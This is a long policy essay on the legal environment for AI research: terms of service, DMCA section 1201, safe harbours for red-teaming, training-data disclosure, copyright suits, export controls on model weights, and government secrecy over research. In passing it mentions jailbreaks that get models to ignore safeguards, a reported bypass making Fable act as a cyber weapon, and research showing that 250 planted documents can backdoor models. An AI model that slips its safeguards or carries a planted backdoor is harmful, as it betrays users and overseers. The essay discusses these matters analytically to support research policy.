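The terms of service that forbid distillation often forbid safety testing as well. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it for help, which breaks most companies' rules. Companies can also withhold information about their models as trade secrets. Copyright limits researchers' ability to collect and publish training data, although AI companies are usually the ones accused of infringement.

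### Testing against the terms

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The leading companies' terms prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and let them close accounts without giving a reason. Only three of the seven seemed to have an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning.

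Enforcement was often lax, but even a small risk of suspension grows with repeated testing. If each of 20 tests in a year carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one suspension is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A suspension could also interrupt a researcher's other work, all of which may depend on the same account. Nobody knows how much research the risk of suspension has prevented, because the evidence comes mainly from informal discussions among people who do such tests, which leave out anyone who was deterred entirely.

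Some researchers avoid the problem by studying open-weight models, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

The companies have a reasonable case for these terms. They can't easily tell a researcher's question about nerve agents from a criminal's, and criminals would quickly learn to claim they were doing research.

### Is it illegal to bypass a safeguard?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. An AI system contains copyrighted software, so a researcher who gets past its login or filters might break this law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it may not cover testing whether an AI system shows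 racial bias or produces fake sexual images.

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and several academics asked the Copyright Office to widen it to all research on whether AI is trustworthy. They said that account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and filters on prompts hindered this research. Film and software groups objected that such a broad exemption could extend to Blu-ray players, and that contracts were the real obstacle.

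The Copyright Office largely agreed with the opponents on contracts. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found that the research probably did not infringe copyright, but that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the methods described. An exemption would not have helped, because companies could still close researchers' accounts. The NTIA disagreed, according to the Federal Register (2024). It thought certain prompts could count as bypassing a technical measure and that fear of section 1201 was already discouraging academics.

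The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome *A partial win for AI red teaming* because the Copyright Office had confirmed that common research methods do not by themselves violate section 1201. That should reassure researchers, although a court could disagree with the Office. The decision did nothing about terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Librarian called the exemption process "ill-suited" to such questions and urged Congress to consider them.

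In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office plans to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Security researchers should therefore keep theirs until 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence. The process takes a lot of work. The Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* counts 96 participants and more than 1,000 pages of submissions in a single round.

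### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Contracts are the main obstacle, so companies can remove it themselves. Longpre and colleagues propose that each company make two promises to researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.

The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would not sue such researchers under section 1201, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or its own terms. The second is a technical safe harbour. The company would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal.

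The company would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. A criminal who posed as a researcher would gain little, because the protection depends on what the person did, including how they handled the results. A company cannot promise immunity from prosecution. Some tests, such as trying to make a model produce child abuse images, may themselves be crimes, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own.

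OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In March 2024, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and they alone decided what counted as good faith.

The EU's code of practice has since gone further. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not misusing customers' data, and a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. However, the companies choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish, so the promise may not help an unknown researcher with an ordinary account. Meta refused to sign the code.

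Governments can also write such protection into law. In August 2026, Latvia consulted on a safe harbour for security researchers, though not one specific to AI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### What companies may keep secret

Researchers who know what is in a model's training data can check whether it includes questions from a safety test or harmful documents that somebody planted. Access to the model alone does not reveal that data. But a company may regard its choice of data as a trade secret, and would lose that protection by publishing it.

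California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources and types of data, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and any use of synthetic data, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

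In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law during xAI's lawsuit. xAI had argued that the state was taking its property, but its claim was too abstract to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a ruling by the end of the year.

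Julius Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. This suggests a company can comply without revealing much of value, but it may also mean the summaries are too general to help researchers.

Developers can also defend secrecy on security grounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to put a simple backdoor in models of various sizes. An attacker who knew which websites a developer relied on would know where to plant such documents. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues, on the other side, that a few large companies control information about systems that increasingly shape public life. A summary by type of source would meet most of the public's needs and give an attacker little useful information.

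The state laws on frontier AI and the EU's rules differ in who can see the sensitive parts of safety plans and test results.

| | What the public sees | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety plan and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions that the company must explain | State officials receive summaries of risks from internal use; the company keeps the unredacted documents for five years |
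| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar documents, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor reads the unredacted documents |
| European Union | Summary of training data, including the most heavily used websites; in some cases a summary of the safety plan | The European AI Office receives safety reports from companies that sign the code, and can demand technical documents from others |

In California, the company decides what to redact. The attorney general could demand the unredacted version in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect a false claim. In Illinois, an auditor can compare the two versions every year, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The EU's AI Office can make the same comparison without this conflict of interest, but its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. European officials may therefore know a great deal about a model's dangers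 that independent researchers cannot check.

Many test results would be unlikely to qualify as trade secrets. A competitor gains little from learning that a model on public sale helps users make a pathogen, and could find this out by running the same test. Results for unreleased models and the test questions themselves are more likely to qualify. The American laws would be more useful to researchers if an official could order the release of wrongly redacted results, and this would place little burden on honest companies.

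### Copyright claims against AI developers

AI developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and images to train their models. In the United States, their main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case about Claude's training on books, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could owe damages only for its library of pirated copies. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion for about 500,000 books. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training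 Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

Two days after Alsup's ruling in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered almost no evidence of harm to their sales. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books, an argument Alsup had rejected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, and that a Copyright Office report of May 2025 also concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

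The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to consider the question, held on 29 September 2026 that the developer Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross had built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool on material derived from headnotes, which are short summaries written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database.

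Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes this as a warning to companies such as OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. However, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed directly with the database it had learned from, which is harder to defend than teaching a general-purpose model to write.

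The question therefore remains open. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight more AI suits that month. Some creators have also used section 1201 against developers. In February, three video and podcast makers accused Meta of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to collect training videos, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026). A broad exemption for AI research could weaken such claims, so an exemption to help safety researchers would need to exclude collecting training data for commercial products.

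### Europe's exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of material. A 2019 EU directive lets universities and other research organisations mine works for scientific research without the owner's permission, provided they have lawful access, and a contract cannot take this right away. Anyone else with lawful access may also mine works, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these notices.

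German courts have ruled both for and against AI developers on the exceptions. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that the non-profit LAION could lawfully copy a photographer's picture while building a free dataset for research. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could repeat them. The court held that the exceptions cover analysing a work but not storing it inside a model.

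The European system gives developers a clearer rule than fair use does, but it puts the burden on creators, who receive no payment if they do nothing. An author has to know about the opt-out and use it before a developer collects the work, and may have no control over copies on other people's websites.

U.S. university researchers may break digital locks to build collections of books or films for text mining. Since 2024, academics at other institutions have been able to use these collections on the host university's computers, but they cannot receive copies because the U.S. Copyright Office feared that distributing them would harm the market for the originals. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contrasts this narrower right with text-mining rules in the EU, Singapore and Japan, which also permit AI training.

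### Who gains from enforcing copyright?

Litigation favours companies that can afford it. Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal ended (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Anthropic announced its $1.5 billion settlement the same week it said it had raised $13 billion. Buying and scanning millions of books, which Alsup found lawful, is also far beyond a university group's budget. Lower fees for small developers and non-profit researchers would reduce large companies' advantage without making training data free for everyone.

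Lawsuits also give developers a reason to hide their training data, because a published list could be used as evidence against them. In February 2023, Meta published a paper listing the datasets behind its first Llama model, including a collection of pirated books. Writers cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition may also explain the change.

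Public datasets benefit safety because outsiders can inspect them, which they can't do with data that a company keeps private. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION's largest dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

Rights holders have a strong case. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and their models would be worth little without the writing they were trained on. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the lawyer Maxwell Pritt, at a Senate hearing in 2025, accused AI companies of the "largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". If models replace the people whose work trained them, fewer people will be able to earn a living by writing. Safety research also does not require free training data for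 commercial products. Researchers need to inspect the data, and they can do that whether or not the developer paid for it.

So far, enforcement has paid creators unevenly. The $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement is often shared between author and publisher, and it compensates for piracy, not for training. Books not registered with the Copyright Office in time did not qualify. Licensing deals can provide regular income, but mostly to publishers and agencies with large collections.

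Creators and safety researchers both benefit from disclosure of training data. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a developer had used their work. Researchers could use similar records to look for planted documents or leaked test questions. A developer could borrow an approach from the American rules on text mining and let approved researchers search its training data on its own computers, but not download it. Developers would probably agree only if courts limited the use of the searches as evidence against them, and rights holders would have good reason to oppose such a limit.

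## Can export controls keep AI models and know-how inside a country?

Intellectual property law leaves a developer free to share its own model, but export control law can limit what even the rightful owner may send to foreign countries and people. These controls are meant to stop rivals from using a country's technology to strengthen their armed forces and economies, as Cremean (2026) describes for American AI. They work best on goods like machine tools, which customs officers can stop at a port. They work less well on AI models, because a developer can send a copy abroad in hours without going through customs.

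### Goods, software and technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main American export rules, which cover goods, software and technology. An AI chip is a good, and a program that runs on it is software. Technology means know-how. The statute defines it as information "in tangible or intangible form" that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A chip's blueprint is technology, and so is an engineer's explanation of it over the phone.

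BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and the licence requirements for each one depend on the destination. An item that is not on the list can usually be exported without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or is intended for a forbidden use such as a weapons programme.

Know-how can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can hardly read. The rule also does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

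The rules exclude published material, meaning anything the public can get and share without restriction. They also exclude most fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

### The same weights, before and after release

Suppose BIS requires a licence to send a certain model's weights to Brazil. The developer would then need one to email the weights to a laboratory in São Paulo, or to give them to a Brazilian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If the developer posts the weights on a public website, they are no longer controlled, and the laboratory, the engineer and a company in Beijing can all download them without a licence. Any training code and notes that the developer kept private are still controlled.

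The law therefore depends on whether the weights are secret, not on how dangerous they are. This is reasonable because a licence cannot keep a file from people who can download it anyway. But the exclusion treats a cautious developer worse than a bold one. A developer that gives its weights only to 20 vetted researchers, some of them abroad, has not published them and may need licences, whereas it would need none if it released them to everybody.

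### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and developers would have needed a licence to send their weights to most countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

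The control extended to weights made abroad with advanced chips based on American technology. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send it to India. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could keep controlled weights in most countries without a licence if the data centre was secure enough.

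The security conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) were stricter than anything in the state AI laws. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year, and the weights had to stay on devices that no other organisation used. The company also had to cap how fast data could leave through each route to the weights. If a route was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second (2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds), much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

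BIS exempted open-weight models partly because its rules did not cover published technology, according to the National Law Review. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

The threshold would have risen with open releases. If anyone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, BIS would no longer have controlled closed models trained with fewer. A second threshold would have applied to published models that a company improved privately. It would have been 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher, which comes to 7.5 × 10^25 in this example.

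This stopped BIS from restricting models that were no better than what people could download, as long as the computing power used to train a model was a good measure of its quality. Because it is only a rough measure, a developer in China could have lifted controls on much better American models by publishing a mediocre one that had taken enormous computing power to train.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 and deleted the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and forbidden uses still apply to unpublished weights. BIS can also impose an immediate licence requirement on an individual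 company by writing to it, without issuing a public rule.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

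*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and made it work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The letter's legality is doubtful. A customer who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or source code, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Officials could argue that distillation lets customers extract a model's know-how. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code,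 which the deemed export rule excludes even though an expert can laboriously turn it back into source code. The comparison is fair, although the campaigns against Claude were much larger than any ordinary attempt to reverse-engineer a program.

A narrower approach would control dangerous answers instead of the whole model. If a chatbot gives a foreign user instructions that are necessary to build a controlled weapon, those instructions may count as technology under export rules, whether a person or a model wrote them. Just Security reported that the Law Reform Institute tested public models with a specialist in arms export rules and found that the models could produce information that would probably be subject to control. A developer could comply by blocking certain answers, without a noticeable effect on most users.

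On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June, but no court settled the question that month, and the withdrawal made a ruling less likely.

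### Where controls can still affect open-weight models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work on published weights only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that users of a model need and only a few suppliers can provide. The download is a poor chokepoint because anyone who has the file can pass it on.

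Computing power is a more promising target for export controls, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control it when it deleted the entry for model weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will rent significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already rent to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

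"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip in 2023. This threshold is low enough to affect a company that wants to train a large model or serve millions of customers, so the control may slow a foreign AI industry. But a two-terabyte model fits into the memory of about 25 H100s, a thirtieth of the threshold, so the control would do little to stop a small criminal group from renting enough chips to run a model it had downloaded.

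Export controls could limit the spread of open model weights only before release, while the developer has the only copies. A government could require a licence to publish the weights, but the developer would then have to know who was downloading them. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about foreign risks. The checks also wouldn't apply to weights that foreign developers publish.

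In 2026, some American officials suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes an industry campaign against the idea and agrees that a ban would be a mistake, but argues that open models should still have to meet safety requirements. Export law is an odd tool for this because the models come from China and people there already have them.

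### China's draft list

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Most of the 40 would instead need an export licence.

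China's draft export rules cover companies that deploy a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not companies that let foreigners use a model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

| | US diffusion rule (never enforced) | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
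|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above the threshold, with an exception for allies | No licence in most cases | Licence or ban if the model contains listed technology |
| Use over the internet | Allowed | Disputed since June 2026 | Allowed |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| New open release | Exempt | Exempt | Simplified licensing |

The United States and China therefore chose nearly the same scope for their controls. Neither can recall published weights, and both want their companies to sell AI services abroad. The main difference is that China's proposal could require a licence for open releases. Even a simplified licence would let officials delay or block a release before anyone could download the weights, whereas an American developer can publish without one.

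How strictly China would use this power is unclear. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that Chinese companies kept publishing capable models. The commerce ministry describes the new list as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But the same catalogue has served as a bargaining tool before. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

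Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, even though the ministries were taking comments until 15 November. This included exports already under way, according to a trade consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Registration lets the government see who is sending what abroad before it decides what to forbid. The United States never collected such information about model weights, so BIS had to largely estimate its threshold.

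### Who would notice a violation?

Export controls depend on exporters to check their customers and keep records, and officials investigate some cases afterwards. Many physical goods still get through illegally. In 2025, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Model weights are harder to trace than chips, which have serial numbers and must be physically shipped. Officials would probably learn of an illegal transfer of weights only from an informant or an intercepted message.

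A control on weights therefore mainly affects companies that intend to obey the law, rather than thieves, who are already breaking it. Most of these companies don't want to give a closed model to a competitor in China anyway. The control would matter most when an American company wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre, because the government could then require good security. The diffusion rule's conditions required this, and BIS has not replaced them with anything similar.

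Controls on access are even harder to comply with, because an internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship. If a developer has 10 million users, 4 million of them foreign, an identity check that correctly spots 99% of the foreigners would still let 40,000 through. The developer can be fined more than $370,000 per violation even if the violation was unintentional, so the only safe choice is to switch the model off. Many people also use a model through another company's product. After the June letter, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they needed to check their own users' nationality.

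### Foreign staff and joint research

A control on weights alone would hardly affect a closed model's customers, but it would affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model, and that in the long run frontier companies would struggle to recruit abroad. Officials exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks after the June letter, which suggests that they came to see the first problem. A company could apply for a licence for each employee, but a researcher with offers from several countries may not want to wait for one.

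Safety research has the same difficulty. A team that tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons may produce controlled information, and would then need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to prevent the spread of such weapons may be making the weapons more likely. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the US government's unpublished testing framework leaves it unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments, which could also create obstacles for Britain's AI Security Institute.

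Vague rules could also make universities overcautious, as with the distillation bill. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that allies who find American policy unpredictable may build their own alternatives, and Washington would then know less about where models are going. Supporters of controls can reply that allies would get exceptions, as they did under the diffusion rule. But a new administration can quickly cancel those exceptions, which makes it hard to plan a research programme around them.

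### Publish early, or not at all?

The publication exclusion gives developers a reason to publish their models, because doing so removes the need for licences. A frontier company is unlikely to give away a model worth billions of dollars to avoid licensing work. The incentive is stronger for universities and open-weight developers, which intend to publish anyway. They might skip a few months of private testing with foreign experts, since the testing could require licences and the release would not. Skipping these tests would make the release less safe, because a developer can withhold a model with dangerous abilities only if they are found before release.

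Officials know they will lose control of a model once it is released, so they have a strong incentive to intervene beforehand, by letter or by an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June. Developers who expect this may keep their best models closed.

Little evidence shows which effect is stronger. The diffusion rule was never in use, the June letter concerned closed models and lasted 18 days, and China's list is still a draft. But governments could remove the penalty on careful release without waiting for an answer. BIS could let developers share unpublished weights with vetted safety testers in allied countries without a licence, if the testers protect the weights about as well as the developer does.

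## Can a government keep research from being published?

Most export controls do not apply to published research, so a government that wants to keep a finding secret has to act before it is published. American law offers five main ways to do this, most of which apply only to people with some tie to the government.

| Power | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | An inventor can avoid it by not applying |
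| Classification | Information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | It does not cover a company's independent work |
| "Born secret" rule | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material, whoever works it out | Congress wrote it for nuclear data only |
| Prepublication review | Writing by people who agreed to submit it, such as intelligence officers | Nobody else has to take part |
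| Court order against publication | In principle, anything | The government must meet a very high standard of proof |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can read patent applications. If an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022. They rarely affect AI developers, who mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

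Whether the government can classify information depends on its connection to that information. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 also excludes basic research that is not clearly related to national security. If a company makes a discovery with its own money and staff, officials cannot simply classify it. They have more control over people who accept security clearances and sign agreements to protect what they learn. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, and he lost his earnings from the book.

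### Nuclear secrets and the courts

The Atomic Energy Act treats data on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In March 1979 a federal judge used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

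An order that stops someone from publishing is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it violates the right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use might meet that standard. A paper on training AI models more cheaply almost certainly would not, although it might help a rival more in the long run.

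A born-secret rule for AI would therefore need a new law and would face a serious challenge in court. Its scope would also be hard to define, because millions of people use the mathematics behind AI, while few outside weapons laboratories need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb.

### Classified or unrestricted

In 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego, days before it opened, because scientists from the Soviet bloc were due to attend. A National Academy of Sciences panel then studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damage from these transfers, and recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

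President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in a directive, NSDD-189. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Before awarding a grant, an agency must decide whether the work needs to be classified. If it does not, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". This prevents officials from creating a vague middle category of research that is unclassified but still restricted from publication.

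The directive appears to remain in force. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, and the Pentagon told its staff in 2010 to follow it. No president is known to have revoked it, though one could do so with a signature. Its exception for statutes also allows for export controls. An agency can also put a clause in a research contract that requires its approval before publication, but the work then no longer counts as fundamental research. Newer security rules mostly restrict who may take part in research, not whether the results can be published.

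NSDD-189 also does not cover research that AI companies pay for themselves. The companies have free-speech rights, but the federal government has not promised to keep their unclassified work unrestricted.

### The letter of 1977

Cryptography, the science of codes, has tested these powers more thoroughly than any other field. Until the 1970s, the NSA employed most of the Americans who knew much about it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The following year, three researchers at MIT developed a practical system based on the idea, called RSA after their initials.

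In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, warning that a forthcoming conference on cryptography might break the arms export rules. He wrote that the ideas, "uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect" (quoted in Rachelandthecity, 2026, *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA*). Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

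Meyer's letter had no legal force, but it still changed how researchers at Stanford and MIT shared their work. Stanford's lawyers were less confident of protecting students than of protecting a professor, so Hellman presented two students' work at the conference while the students stood beside him. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for several months while it took legal advice. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms rules to censor cryptographers' publications would be unconstitutional.

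### George Davida's invention

By then the government had tried a more formal method, the patent secrecy order. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device. In April 1978 he received an order that forbade him to discuss it, under threat of prison. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded his work as ordinary open research.

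The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly and complained to officials in Washington. The government withdrew the order in June, after about six weeks. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed a mistake by officials below him. A group of private inventors in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, had to wait about six months for the government to withdraw the order they had received.

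Both withdrawals followed publicity. The law had not changed, and an inventor without a university chancellor's support might have waited much longer.

### Inman asks for restraint

Inman took the unusual step of making his case publicly, in a speech in January 1979. He argued that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages from the NSA, or expose weaknesses in American codes. The harm was real, because an agency that reads other countries' communications loses information when those countries adopt better encryption, and the public seldom hears about the loss.

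The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then formed a study group of researchers and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publishing them, the agency could suggest changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida was the only member to dissent. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists in other fields that if they did not accept something similar, public anger over leaks would lead to compulsory controls.

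The NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it received, and researchers gradually lost interest in the scheme. The agency could do little about those who stayed out, and it couldn't guarantee secrecy even when an author's employer cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977. Somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

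Officials also continued to use secrecy orders clumsily. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. Its three Israeli inventors had already described it at conferences. The order was lifted within days of their protest, reportedly with help from the NSA, which by then had more to lose from a quarrel with academics.

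### Bernstein goes to court

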